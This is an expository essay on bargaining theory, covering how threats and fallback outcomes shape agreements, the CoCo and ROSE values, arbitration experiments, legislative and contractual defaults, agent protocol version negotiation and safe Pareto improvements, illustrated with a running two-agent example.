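- A new action that only duplicates a mixture of existing actions changes nothing.
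- A player never loses by gaining a new action.

They defend the last condition by supposing an arbitrator makes the decision. An arbitrator would naturally avoid penalising players for revealing more options, since those options may raise the total. But some new options only make a player more dangerous.

### Threats that build a reputation

Nash assumed that players could bind themselves to their threats. Abreu and Pearce showed that a reputation for stubbornness can replace this commitment. In their 2007 model, two players choose actions in every round while they bargain, and these actions determine their payoffs until they agree. They can sign an enforceable contract at any time. If both players are certain to be rational, the game has many equilibria, with very different divisions of the surplus.

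Abreu and Pearce then add a tiny chance that each player is a stubborn type who keeps the same demand and action until the other gives in. A rational player can pretend to be stubborn, so the bargaining becomes a war of attrition. The first player to drop the pretence gets only what the other has offered. Ben therefore has a reason to keep up a sabotage that lowers his own payoff by 1 each round, because stopping would show Ada that he was pretending.

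The longer Ben holds out, the more likely it seems that he is truly stubborn. In equilibrium, the probability that Ada assigns to this grows at the rate

r × (Ben's offer to Ada − Ada's impasse payoff) / (Ada's demand − Ben's offer to Ada),

where r is the interest rate. The top line is what Ada loses by waiting and the bottom line is what she would gain if Ben gave in. Ada's reputation grows according to the same formula with the names reversed. A player whose reputation grows more slowly is at a disadvantage and may have to give in at the very start. The chance of this approaches 1 as stubborn types become rarer.

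With an interest rate of 10% a year, the formula gives these growth rates for three pairs of strategies:

| Ben | Ada | Growth of Ben's reputation | Growth of Ada's reputation | Likely to give in at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands 7.5 and sabotages | Demands 6 and defects | 50% | 40% | Ada |
| Demands 7.5 and defects | Demands 6 and defects | 23% | 33% | Ben |
| Demands 8 and sabotages | Demands 4.5 and defects | 140% | 150% | Ben |

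In the first row, if each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being truly stubborn once they have announced their demands, Ada gives in at once 75% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, this rises to 94%. Ben would lose this advantage if he made the same demand without the sabotage, or if he demanded 8 while Ada asked only for the 4.5 that Nash's theory gives her.

A player's safest strategy is to demand its share from Nash's threat game and carry out Nash's threat until the other player agrees. Abreu and Pearce proved that this secures almost all of that share when stubborn types are rare enough. Since the two shares use up everything there is to divide, neither player can expect much more. The result holds even if some stubborn types follow complicated strategies that respond to the other player. It requires enforceable contracts and a small chance that each player is a stubborn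 type who always follows Nash's strategy.

Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's solution another foundation. They formalise a suggestion about choosing among equilibria that Nash made but didn't pursue, then apply similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off game.

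Being able to leave for a good enough payoff can remove the benefit of a reputation for stubbornness. *Reputational Bargaining II* (Pei, 2023) explains a 2002 result by Compte and Jehiel. In their model, each side can leave for a payoff that is better than giving in to a stubborn opponent but worse than the ordinary bargaining outcome. Suppose Ada and Ben would normally agree on (6, 6), and each would get 4.5 by giving in to a stubborn opponent or 5 by leaving. Ada would leave rather than give in, so Ben would gain nothing by pretending to be stubborn. Ada would gain nothing by pretending either, so they settle at (6, 6).

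This model has only one stubborn type on each side, and Pei leaves open what happens with a richer set of types. It also doesn't let either side take harmful actions during the talks. Leaving would protect Ada from sabotage only if Ben couldn't continue it after she left.

### Threats that rely on surrender

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022) objects that the CoCo value encourages everyone to invent nastier ways to hurt each other. If Ben acquires an option that he doesn't care about but that Ada would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value lets him demand $500 for not using it.

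Diffractor traces the problem to the condition that a player never loses by gaining a new action. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel has to go straight, so any sensible opponent swerves. If the driver had a steering wheel, the opponent could insist on taking turns. Ada might reasonably make way for someone who cannot avoid harming her, but it doesn't follow that she should give in to someone who could choose not to harm her.

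Ben chooses sabotage only because he expects Ada to yield. It isn't his best reply to anything she does, so if the talks sometimes failed, he would wish he had chosen a different fallback. Diffractor therefore proposes using a Nash equilibrium as the fallback and splitting the surplus evenly. In the running example, Ben's best reply to defection is to defect, so the fallback returns to (1, 1) and the agreement to (6, 6).

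Diffractor prefers a broader idea, the correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal assigns each player an action and neither player can gain by ignoring the signal if the other follows it. Traffic lights are an example. Agents that can carry out a joint agreement can probably also coordinate on a joint fallback, and correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

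A game can have many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor offers no principled way to choose among them. Suppose Ada and Ben's fallback is a game of Chicken. If only one of them swerves, that agent gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. Ada going straight while Ben swerves is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Splitting the surplus evenly gives (7.5, 4.5) if the first equilibrium is the fallback and (4.5, 7.5) if the second is. A coin toss between the two is also a correlated equilibrium, and leads to (6, 6). None of these fallbacks involves a threat in Diffractor's sense, but Ada and Ben still have to settle on one.

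Some commenters on Diffractor's essay defended the CoCo value's use of threats. One appealed to updateless and functional decision theory, which evaluate an agent's whole policy instead of each act. Sabotage is a bad act once talks have failed, but a policy of sabotaging after failure may be good if it makes failure less likely and improves the agreement. Similarly, a driver in Chicken who can choose any policy can adopt one of going straight if bargaining breaks down, without having to remove the steering wheel.

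This reply shows that a threat can be rational even if carrying it out leaves the agent that made it worse off, but it doesn't show that the other agent should yield. Ada can choose a policy too. If she never makes concessions to have a threat withdrawn and Ben knows this, he gains nothing by threatening her. Suppose they would agree on (6, 6) without a threat. Ben gets 7.5 if he threatens and Ada yields, and 0 if she refuses, so the threat is worthwhile only if he thinks she is more than 80% likely to yield. The theories don't determine which agent gets to fix its policy first. If each acts as though it did, Ben makes the threat, Ada refuses, and Ben carries it out.

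Another commenter suggested that the disagreement point should reflect what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. That would make it a prediction rather than a tool for winning concessions. But agents that usually agree have little evidence about what happens when they don't, so the commenter proposed learning from the cases in which bargaining fails.

### Refusing on a sliding scale

An agent that rejects every unfair offer can't be exploited, but it can't agree with anyone who has a slightly different idea of fairness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a compromise.

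In his example, two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, full cooperation gives (12, 12) and full defection gives (8, 8).

Suppose Ben will cooperate only if he can defect in one round while Ada cooperates throughout, which would give Ada 9 and Ben 14. Ada would get only 8 by refusing, but Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse anyway. If other agents could see in her code that she would accept, they would offer her nothing better.

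Suppose Ben honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair, while Ada believes that (12, 12) is. If she accepted his split, she would reward agents for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. But she can safely accept (10, 11), because it gives Ben less than the 12 he would get under her split. Ben can accept it too, because it gives Ada less than the 11 he considers fair for her. Both do better than they would by defecting throughout.

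An agent can prepare a list of acceptable outcomes that starts with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is less fair to the agent but also worse for the other side, as in (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), where the agent's payoff comes first. If the outcomes become too lopsided, the agent falls back on the equilibrium without cooperation. It also has to account for the other side's opportunities elsewhere. A seller who responds to an unfairly low price by selling half as much won't deter a buyer who can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

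Refusing at random has a similar effect. Suppose one player proposes to keep 60 of 100 units, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the other player considers an even split fair, it can accept with a probability just below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 50 units, so it gains nothing by asking for more than 50.

Ada can respond to Ben's sabotage threat this way. If he demands 7.5, she accepts with a probability just below 80%, so he expects slightly less than the 6 he could have had without threatening. If he makes the threat anyway, she averages about 3, compared with 4.5 if she always gives in. The policy is worthwhile only if it deters enough threats, so Ben has to know about it before he commits.

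The penalty also has to be larger if other agents are easier to exploit. Suppose Ben can't tell agents apart and one in ten always gives in. To make the threat unprofitable, the other nine have to limit his average payoff to 5.83, so they can accept only about 78% of the time.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a version without a penalty, in which each agent gets what the other considers fair for it. In the repeated game, Ada would get 11 and Ben 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). But Ben would get 12 however little he thought Ada deserved. Another commenter objected that this would give him no reason to treat her well, whereas even a tiny penalty would give him one.

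The sliding scale starts from a fair outcome, for which Yudkowsky assumed some "magical" definition. If Ada regarded the CoCo value as fair, she would accept (4.5, 7.5) without any penalty.

### The ROSE value

Later in 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", as a standard that is less sensitive to threats. The simplest case has only one player who acts, while the other can only pay. Suppose Ben has three possible actions:

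| Ben's action | Ada | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Ada | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Ignore Ada | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sabotage Ada | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Left alone, Ben would ignore Ada and get 4. Under the ROSE value, Ada pays Ben just enough to make him help instead, leaving her with 8 and him with 4. The CoCo value uses Ben's sabotage as the fallback and gives Ada 3 and Ben 9. If Ben made the sabotage worse, leaving Ada with −8, the CoCo value would give Ada 1 and Ben 11, but the ROSE value would not change.

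Diffractor's earlier proposal would start from Ben's own best action, ignoring Ada, and give (5, 7). But if Ben's preferences changed slightly, so that he got 4.01 from sabotage, sabotage would become his best action and an even split of the surplus would give about (2, 10). Agents would therefore have a reason to acquire a taste for sabotage before bargaining, as a commenter had warned. The ROSE value would give Ben only 4.01.

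Diffractor proved that when only one player acts, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions. The agreement must be efficient, and each player must get at least what it could secure alone. Adding duplicate actions must not change the outcome. The player who acts must never lose by having more actions, and must gain nothing from being able to destroy payoffs at no loss to itself.

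The proof works by changing the game step by step. Suppose first that Ben can only help Ada or press a button that gives (8, 4). He can secure 4, and Ada gets at least 8 whatever he does. The total is 12, so they must get exactly (8, 4).

Next, Ben gains the power to destroy any part of either payoff, which by assumption changes nothing. He then gains the options to ignore or sabotage Ada. These duplicate outcomes he could already produce by pressing the button and destroying some of the payoffs, so adding them also changes nothing.

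Finally, removing the button and the power to destroy leaves the original game. Ben can't gain by losing options, so he gets at most 4. He can still secure 4 by ignoring Ada, so he gets exactly 4, and because the outcome is efficient, Ada gets the remaining 8.

If both players can act, the ROSE value combines two imaginary games, one for each order of play. The player who goes first commits to an action, expecting the other to reply in its own interest. The first player then pays the other just enough to make it maximise their total payoff instead, and keeps the rest. Ada's ROSE value is half the largest possible total, plus half the difference between what she could get by going first and what Ben could get by going first. Diffractor proved that this solution is efficient, never changes abruptly when payoffs change slightly, and gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

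The protection against threats is only partial. It does work if, for example, Ada gains the power to take 3 from Ben whatever he does. Using that power would reduce his payoff from ignoring her by 3, but it would also reduce the total payoff from helping by 3. She could extract no more than before, and the ROSE value stays at (8, 4).

Now suppose she can take 3 from Ben unless he helps. His best reply is to help even if she pays him nothing, because he then loses only 2. By going first she can extract 10 instead of 8, so the ROSE value moves to (9, 3). A harsher penalty wouldn't gain her any more, because Ben already helps for free. Conditional threats therefore still benefit whoever makes them, but not in proportion to the harm threatened. This is a serious gap, because most threats in negotiations are conditional. If both sides have strong conditional threats, Diffractor expects each to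 have a roughly even chance of getting its own way.

The rule can also be hard on honest sellers. If a baker's only alternative is to throw away a loaf, a customer needs to pay only a cent for it, because that is enough to persuade the baker to sell. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before baking, when the cost of the ingredients still counts.

When players can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, and the players may have to bargain over which one to choose. Ada and Ben have only one. Whether the fallback is (4, 2), (1, 1) or (−3, 0), each could get at most 8 without pushing the other below its fallback payoff. The ROSE outcome is halfway between Ada's best outcome and Ben's, at (6, 6). A player's fallback payoff matters only if it limits what the other can ask for. If Ada's were 5, Ben could ask for no more than 7, and the ROSE outcome would be (6.5, 5.5).

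Ada gets 6 only if both agents accept the rule. Diffractor didn't derive the rule from more basic assumptions about how agents behave, so it doesn't show that Ben would agree to ignore his advantage if he could commit to sabotage.

### Bargaining rules and spending on arms

A threat can waste resources even if nobody carries it out, because agents may use them up preparing it. Suppose Ada and Ben must each give up 0.8 to be able to raid or sabotage. In Nash's threat game above, Ada gains 1 from her threat and Ben gains 1.5 from his, whatever the other does, so both give up the 0.8. They end up with 4.7 and 5.7, although they could have had 6 each if neither had prepared a threat.

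Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, asked how the effort agents put into arming depends on the bargaining rule. In their model, two agents claim the same land. Each splits its labour between producing goods and making guns, which improve its chance of winning a fight for the land. They then divide the land peacefully by a rule both know in advance. Extra land adds less and less to output, so both prefer a division to a fight that gives everything to the winner.

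They compared three rules. "Split the surplus" gives both agents equal gains over the fallback. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Under "equal sacrifice", both agents fall short of their maximum payoffs by the same amount, where an agent's maximum is the most it could get while leaving the other its fallback payoff.

Agents that start with equal resources buy the most guns under the split-the-surplus rule, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each gets half the land under every rule, so both are best off under equal sacrifice, where they keep the most labour for production. Guns bring less reward under this rule because the fallback affects the division only indirectly, by limiting what the other side could get.

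The same three rules give Ben very different rewards for his sabotage threat:

| Rule | Ben's share if the fallback is (1, 1) | Ben's share if the fallback is (−3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 6 | 7.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6 | 6.3 |
| Equal sacrifice | 6 | 6 |

Ben would spend up to 1.5 on the means of sabotage under the first rule, about 0.3 under the second and nothing under the third. The rules give different results here because no protocol gives either agent more than 8. If Ada and Ben could divide the 12 freely, all three rules would give Ben 7.5, so changing the rule would not discourage him from acquiring the means of sabotage.

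Anbarci and colleagues left out the Nash solution because it was hard to compare analytically, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai-Smorodinsky. They also simulated agents with unequal resources or technology. Equal sacrifice remained best for both agents unless the differences were large, in which case sometimes no rule was preferred by both.

They conclude that norms against threats can be useful even when everyone continues to arm. Diplomats who condemn the use of threats may help maintain such a norm. Self-interested agents therefore have a practical reason to limit threat advantage, in addition to Rawls's moral one. But the agents in the model can't abandon the rule after arming. In practice, an agent that has built up a strong threat has a reason to insist on a rule that rewards threats.

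A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds gains from trade. If these gains are large, the equal-sacrifice and split-the-surplus rules can each support peace without arming, while Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. If the gains are small enough, the agents arm under every rule the paper considers.

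## Defaults fixed in advance by a rule or a third party

Ada and Ben would have less reason to prepare threats if neither could choose the fallback after a breakdown. A default scheme takes that choice away. A legislature, a court, a platform operator or the agents themselves may set up such a scheme. In many public-sector wage negotiations, for example, an arbitrator sets the wage if the union and the employer can't agree.

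### Three defaults for Ada and Ben

Suppose a third party can enforce any of three defaults: a plain, even-handed but somewhat wasteful protocol that pays (5, 5); a coin toss between X and Y; or X itself.

| Default | Disagreement point | Surplus | Agreements that leave neither agent worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain protocol | (5, 5) | 2 | Lotteries that pick X between 25% and 75% of the time |
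| Coin toss between X and Y | (6, 6) on average | 0 | Only the even lottery |
| X | (8, 4) | 0 | Only X |

With the plain protocol as the default, the Nash solution is (6, 6), so each agent loses only 1 if they fail to agree, compared with 5 if the default were mutual defection. But Ada would now refuse Y, because it gives her 4 and the default gives her 5, and Ben would refuse X for the same reason. Without lotteries, they would always end up with the plain protocol and a total of 10, although X and Y both total 12.

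The coin toss, like a random dictator, leaves Ada and Ben nothing to bargain over if an average of 6 is as good to them as a certain 6. If the payoffs were money and both agents disliked risk, they might both prefer a guaranteed 5.9 to the toss, and so would still have something to negotiate.

A coin toss also requires the third party to know which protocols to toss between. If it asks the agents to nominate the protocols, neither has a reason to nominate one that leaves the other much. The plain protocol is less efficient, but a third party can write it without knowing what X and Y are worth to anyone.

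If X is the default, Ada already has the most that any protocol can give her, so Ben has nothing to offer her. He gets 4 whether he signs or not.

### When one side makes the only proposal

The effect of a default also depends on who can make proposals. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, the budget is the amount the law prescribes for that case, called the reversion. The official (the "agenda setter") wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what the voters will accept.

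Suppose a single voter decides the result, wants a budget of 50, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the reversion is 30, a no vote leaves the budget 20 below what the voter wants. The voter will therefore accept any budget from 30 to 70, so the setter proposes 70. If the reversion is 0, the setter can get 100.

| Reversion budget | Largest budget the voter will accept | Distance from what the voter wants |
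|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 10 |

When the reversion is below 50, raising it by one unit lowers the approved budget by one unit. When it is above 50, the voter rejects any increase and the reversion stands. If others could propose rival budgets, competition would bring the result to 50 in the first two cases as well.

Voters can therefore gain from a law that lets the official spend some money without their approval, a result Romer and Rosenthal called "seemingly perverse". If every dollar requires their approval, a no vote closes the schools, and the official can exploit that.

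With several voters, the reversion can affect whose vote is decisive. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money the department can get for the new one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if the bridge is worth replacing, the size of the new one would not depend on the condition of the old one.

The same logic applies if Ada can make Ben one final offer. A generous default protects the agent who can't make proposals, in this case Ben. If the default is mutual defection, Ada can offer X, which gives Ben 4. If it is the plain protocol, she has to leave him 5 and gets 7 herself. If it is the coin toss, she has to leave him 6.

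School districts in Oregon needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit, which depended on their spending in 1916 and was zero in many districts. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" raised the reversion, the amount a district could spend if voters rejected its budget, to at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. The evidence comes from one state, and Romer and Rosenthal devised the model being tested, but the budgets were real, and the change in the law makes the evidence more convincing than a simple comparison between districts.

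Romer and Rosenthal also warned about proposals in the 1970s to make the US Congress review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. The aim was to eliminate wasteful programmes. But if legislators are unwilling to let a programme lapse, an agency that controls its own budget proposal may get more money when the alternative is no funding.

### Whether mild defaults cause more failures

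Talks never fail in the setter model, because the setter knows exactly what will pass, which real negotiators don't know. In the game where Ada and Ben insist or give way, a milder fallback seemed to make failure more likely, and experiments on arbitration have tested this idea with money at stake.

The best-known study is *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990; published in *Econometrica* in 1992). Pairs of people repeatedly bargained over a sum of money, changing their demands until these matched or time ran out. In the first rounds there was no arbitrator, and pairs who failed to agree lost the whole sum. In later rounds, a computer acted as arbitrator and drew each award at random from a fixed distribution, so bargaining tactics could not influence it.

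Disputes were much rarer when failure to agree destroyed the whole sum. Among the versions with ordinary arbitration, disputes were also rarer when the awards varied more. Ashenfelter and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that people disliked the risk of an extreme award.

Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, ran a similar experiment with separate groups for the two conditions. In each condition, 25 fixed pairs of students played 12 rounds of dividing 100 chips worth 24 cents each. Both partners first proposed a division. If the proposals didn't match, each partner either accepted the other's or stuck to their own. If both accepted, a coin toss chose between the proposals. If both stuck, there was a dispute. This is the insist-or-give-way game with a lottery when both give way.

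A dispute left both partners with nothing if there was no arbitration. Arbitration gave both the same award, which averaged about 45 chips and could not exceed 50. An equal split was therefore at least as good as arbitration for both partners, however they felt about risk.

| | Rounds 1–6 | Rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes without arbitration | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Disputes with arbitration | 36.7% | 22.0% |
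| Average chips lost per pair without arbitration | 18.0 | 6.7 |
| Average chips lost per pair with arbitration | about 3.7 | about 2.2 |

Arbitration doubled the dispute rate in the early rounds and tripled it in the later ones. Bolton and Katok describe the increase as similar in size to the one Ashenfelter and colleagues found. But a pair lost all 100 chips in a dispute without arbitration and only about 10 with it. The last two rows of the table multiply these losses by the dispute rates, and there the pairs with arbitration lost far less. Similarly, if Ada and Ben failed to agree, they would lose 2 in total with the plain protocol as the fallback and 10 with mutual defection. The plain protocol would therefore be the better fallback unless it made them fail more than five times as often.

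This comparison leaves out the arbitrator's fee and any harm that disputes do to a lasting relationship. It also assumes that the arbitrator can find a division nearly as good as one the parties would choose. That is easy when the parties are dividing chips, but to set a complicated wage schedule, the arbitrator may need to know preferences that neither side wants to reveal.

Arbitration also slowed learning. By one estimate, each past dispute made another dispute about 16 percentage points less likely without arbitration and about 10 points less likely with it, a difference that was statistically significant under two of the three methods Bolton and Katok used. The gap between the partners' opening proposals started at about 20 chips in both groups. Each dispute then narrowed it by more than 9 chips without arbitration, but by only about 2 with it. People who lost everything in a dispute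 quickly moderated their demands, but arbitration protected people from that loss and so gave them less reason to moderate.

Field studies support the same conclusion. Dickinson's *Alternative dispute resolution* (2014) reviews Canadian public-sector data in which disputes were more common under compulsory arbitration than where workers had the right to strike. Such comparisons are hard to make accurately. Morley Gunderson and colleagues argued that one influential Canadian study had misclassified the rules for over 30% of its negotiations, although its main results held after the correction.

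The laboratory arbitrators were computers, which may have made them a poor model of real ones. *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (Kritikos 2005) used human arbitrators. About 10% of negotiations failed without arbitration, and one in three failed when the arbitrator could impose any division. The higher dispute rate is therefore not limited to arbitration by a random-number generator.

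Bargainers may also fail to agree because they are too optimistic about what the arbitrator will decide. If Ada and Ben are dividing 12 and each expects an award of 7, no division will satisfy both. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, suggested this explanation after an experiment in which 48 pairs bargained under four procedures. All three forms of arbitration led to more disputes than a rule that destroyed the money if the pair disagreed. The form designed to be the most uncertain led to the most disputes, although bargainers who dislike risk should settle more often when the award is less certain.

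Disputes caused by optimism about the arbitrator's decision might be reduced without making the default harsher. In experiments that Dickinson reviewed in 2014, a non-binding recommendation before arbitration reduced disputes, even when the arbitrator later ignored it, because it gave both sides a better idea of what a third party might consider fair. Agents can't be optimistic in this way about a precise default like (5, 5), so dispute rates from arbitration may overstate how often agents would fail to agree under such a default.

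### Defaults that respond to the demands

An arbitrator who splits the difference between the final demands gives both sides a reason not to compromise, which researchers call the "chilling effect". Any concession during the talks makes the default worse for the agent who concedes. Suppose Ada and Ben's default is a lottery halfway between what each last asked for. If Ada asks for 8, which would leave Ben 4, and Ben asks for 6, which would leave Ada 6, the default gives her 7 and him 5. Ben can get back to 6 by asking for 8 too.

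The historian Knut Borchardt argued that this happened in Germany in the late 1920s. As Kritikos describes the argument, unions made excessive wage demands, employers offered no increase, and arbitrators awarded about half of what the unions had asked for. Borchardt's wider claim that the resulting wages helped cause the depression set off a long controversy.

Final-offer arbitration, which US baseball uses for salary disputes, is meant to prevent this. The arbitrator must choose one of the two sides' final offers, so an extreme offer risks losing to a more reasonable one. It seemed to work in Kritikos's experiment, where disputes were only slightly more common than without arbitration and the share of equal splits doubled to 80%.

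Most other experiments found the reverse. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) reports that in the experiment by Ashenfelter and colleagues, the dispute rate was about 10 percentage points higher under final-offer arbitration than under ordinary arbitration with the same distribution of awards. But the arbitrator in those experiments was a computer that ignored the parties' demands, so it couldn't split the difference between them. Kritikos pointed out that this removed the problem final-offer arbitration was supposed to solve.

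The timing of final offers also matters. In the experiment by Dorobiala and colleagues, one party knew more than the other about the strength of its case. When the parties submitted their final offers only after talks had failed, the dispute rate was 15 points higher than under ordinary arbitration. When they submitted the offers first and then had a chance to settle, it was about 4 points lower than under ordinary arbitration. Submitting offers first let both parties see the two possible outcomes of arbitration while they could still avoid it.

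### When the default suits one side

A default that favours one side gives that side a reason to let the talks fail. Kritikos saw this problem in the experiment by Ashenfelter and colleagues, where the average award favoured one member of each pair. The favoured member had reason to demand more than half and to accept a dispute if the other insisted on an equal split.

If X is the default, Ada has no reason to accept anything else. Suppose Ben proposes the even lottery. Ada would get 6 by agreeing and 8 by letting the deadline pass. Instead of walking out, she can stall by asking for more information, reopening settled points, or making offers she knows Ben will refuse. A third party watching the talks may be unable to tell this from an honest disagreement.

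One possible remedy is to charge both agents a fee if they fail to agree. A fee of 2 each would change the disagreement point from (8, 4) to (6, 2), leaving a surplus of 4 and giving Ada a reason to agree. But under the Nash solution they would agree on (8, 4), because an equal fee doesn't change the difference between their fallback payoffs. Ada would stop wrecking the talks only because Ben had agreed to give her the 8 she would have got by wrecking them without the fee.

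To change the division, the fee would have to fall more heavily on Ada. If she alone paid 4, the disagreement point would be (4, 4) and the Nash solution (6, 6). To set such a fee, the third party would need to know in advance whom the default favoured and by how much, and it could use that knowledge to choose a more even default instead.

### The US budget cuts of 2011

Legislators sometimes deliberately make a default bad for everyone so that nobody will want the talks to fail. The US Congress did this in the Budget Control Act of August 2011, which created a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats and gave it until late November to propose at least $1.5 trillion in deficit reduction over ten years. If Congress didn't enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings by mid-January 2012, automatic spending cuts would make up the difference starting in January 2013.

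The cuts, known as the sequester, fell equally on defence, which Republicans particularly wanted to protect, and on other spending, which mattered more to Democrats. They applied almost uniformly across the affected programmes, so agencies couldn't drop the least useful ones. Many politicians in both parties said the cuts were too damaging ever to take effect.

The committee announced on 21 November 2011 that it had failed. Congress later postponed the cuts by two months, but they began on 1 March 2013 and took about $85 billion from that year's budget.

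The most likely explanation is that the default was less harsh for the negotiators than it looked. Republicans who opposed any tax increase could accept spending cuts, even some to defence, more easily than a deal that raised taxes. The Act exempted Social Security and Medicaid and limited the cuts to Medicare, so Democrats could protect the largest social programmes by refusing a deal that cut them. A default deters failure only if each side considers it worse than the agreements the other side would accept.

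The delay also weakened the default. The cuts were not due until thirteen months after the committee failed, with an election in between, so each party could hope to negotiate from a stronger position later. Congress could also rewrite its own default, and in December 2013 it reversed part of the cuts for the next two years.

One failure doesn't show that harsh defaults are useless. Experienced pairs in Bolton and Katok's experiment failed to agree 6.7% of the time, even though failure meant losing everything. But the case does show that when talks fail despite a harsh default, somebody has to carry out the default or admit that it was never binding.

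### Penalty defaults in contract law

Contract law uses unfavourable defaults for a different purpose. A contract can't cover everything, so courts need rules for filling the gaps. The obvious approach is to supply the term that most parties would have chosen. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party would not want. Such a rule, which they called a penalty default, gives that party a reason to raise the subject and negotiate a different term.

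A well-known example of a default fixed by a rule comes from the English case of Hadley v Baxendale (1854). A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering the mill's broken crankshaft for replacement. The owners sued for lost profits, but the court held that a carrier is liable only for losses it could have foreseen when it made the contract.

This rule can lead customers to reveal information. Suppose a delay causes a loss of 10 for nine customers in ten and a loss of 100 for the tenth, and the carrier can't tell them apart. If the carrier has to pay for every loss, a delay costs it 19 on average, and it charges all its customers accordingly. The tenth customer gets cover for a loss of 100 at the average price, so it has good reason to keep quiet about its higher loss. If the carrier is liable for only 10 unless told otherwise, the tenth customer stands to lose 90 by keeping quiet.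 It will speak up and pay extra for full cover, and the carrier will know which parcel to handle with special care.

Ayres and Gertner also discussed contracts for the sale of goods. Under US commercial law, courts will fill in a reasonable price if the contract doesn't state one, but generally won't enforce a contract that doesn't state a quantity. The parties can decide on a quantity far more easily than a court can work out later what they would have wanted, so the law encourages them to do it themselves.

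Other scholars doubt that courts think this way. Eric Posner rejected the idea in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006). But as advice for designing a default, the argument doesn't depend on why judges adopted the existing rules.

The more important limit for Ada and Ben is that a penalty default works by getting parties to discuss a term they could agree on but have not addressed, either because one of them is hiding something or because neither has bothered to raise it. Ada and Ben have already discussed X and Y, and they want different protocols. A penalty for failing to agree might get them to reveal how much they value each protocol, but it would not by itself make either give way.

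### Version negotiation between software agents

Software agents already use default schemes for a simpler problem. Two programs can exchange messages only if they use compatible versions of the same communication standard. Version 1.0 of Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google launched in 2025 for agents from different developers, requires an agent to return an error if it doesn't support the version a client states. If the client states no version, the agent must treat the request as version 0.3.

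The Model Context Protocol connects AI applications to tools and data. Under its November 2025 specification, the application proposes a protocol version, and a server that doesn't support it replies with one it does support, preferably the latest. If the application can't use that version either, it should disconnect.

An error or a disconnection leaves the two programs where they were before they made contact. Treating an unlabelled request as version 0.3 is closer to the plain protocol, because it lets the programs work together in an older format when nobody has chosen a newer one. These rules are adequate because the programs' owners mainly want the connection to work and seldom have opposing interests in the version number.

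The rules cover the format of messages, not the division of gains. If Ada and Ben were A2A agents, they could agree on version 1.0 and use it to send each other offers, but the standard would not specify what to do if she accepted only X and he accepted only Y. Each would at least learn from an error message that the other had refused, but the message would not determine whether they then went back to (4, 2), defected, or adopted a plain protocol that gave them 5 each.

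## Programs that improve on a failed outcome

Somebody has to choose and enforce a default that comes from outside. Ada and Ben could instead write a replacement for a failed outcome into their own strategies. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues give the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory. If both know how likely each is to win, they can hold a lottery with the same odds, so that each keeps its chance of getting the territory without having to fight.

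### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" for a change to the agents' strategies that leaves no agent worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Let p be the pair of strategies that Ada and Ben would otherwise have used. A rule f that turns p into a new pair, f(p), is a safe Pareto improvement if f(p) gives each of them at least as much as p, for every p they might have used.

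Agreeing to the even lottery does not meet this condition. The lottery gives Ada an average of 6, which is better than a clash, but she loses 2 by agreeing to it if Ben would have accepted X. An agent that expects the other to give way will therefore refuse the lottery. Agents can accept a safe Pareto improvement without predicting how the bargaining would have gone.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries send representatives to contest a territory, and if both representatives demand it, the countries go to war. The countries can tell their representatives not to raise an army, but to dislike conflicting demands as much as they would have disliked war. The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but conflicting demands now do much less damage. Each country gives these instructions only if the other does too, because otherwise its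 unarmed representative might face an armed one.

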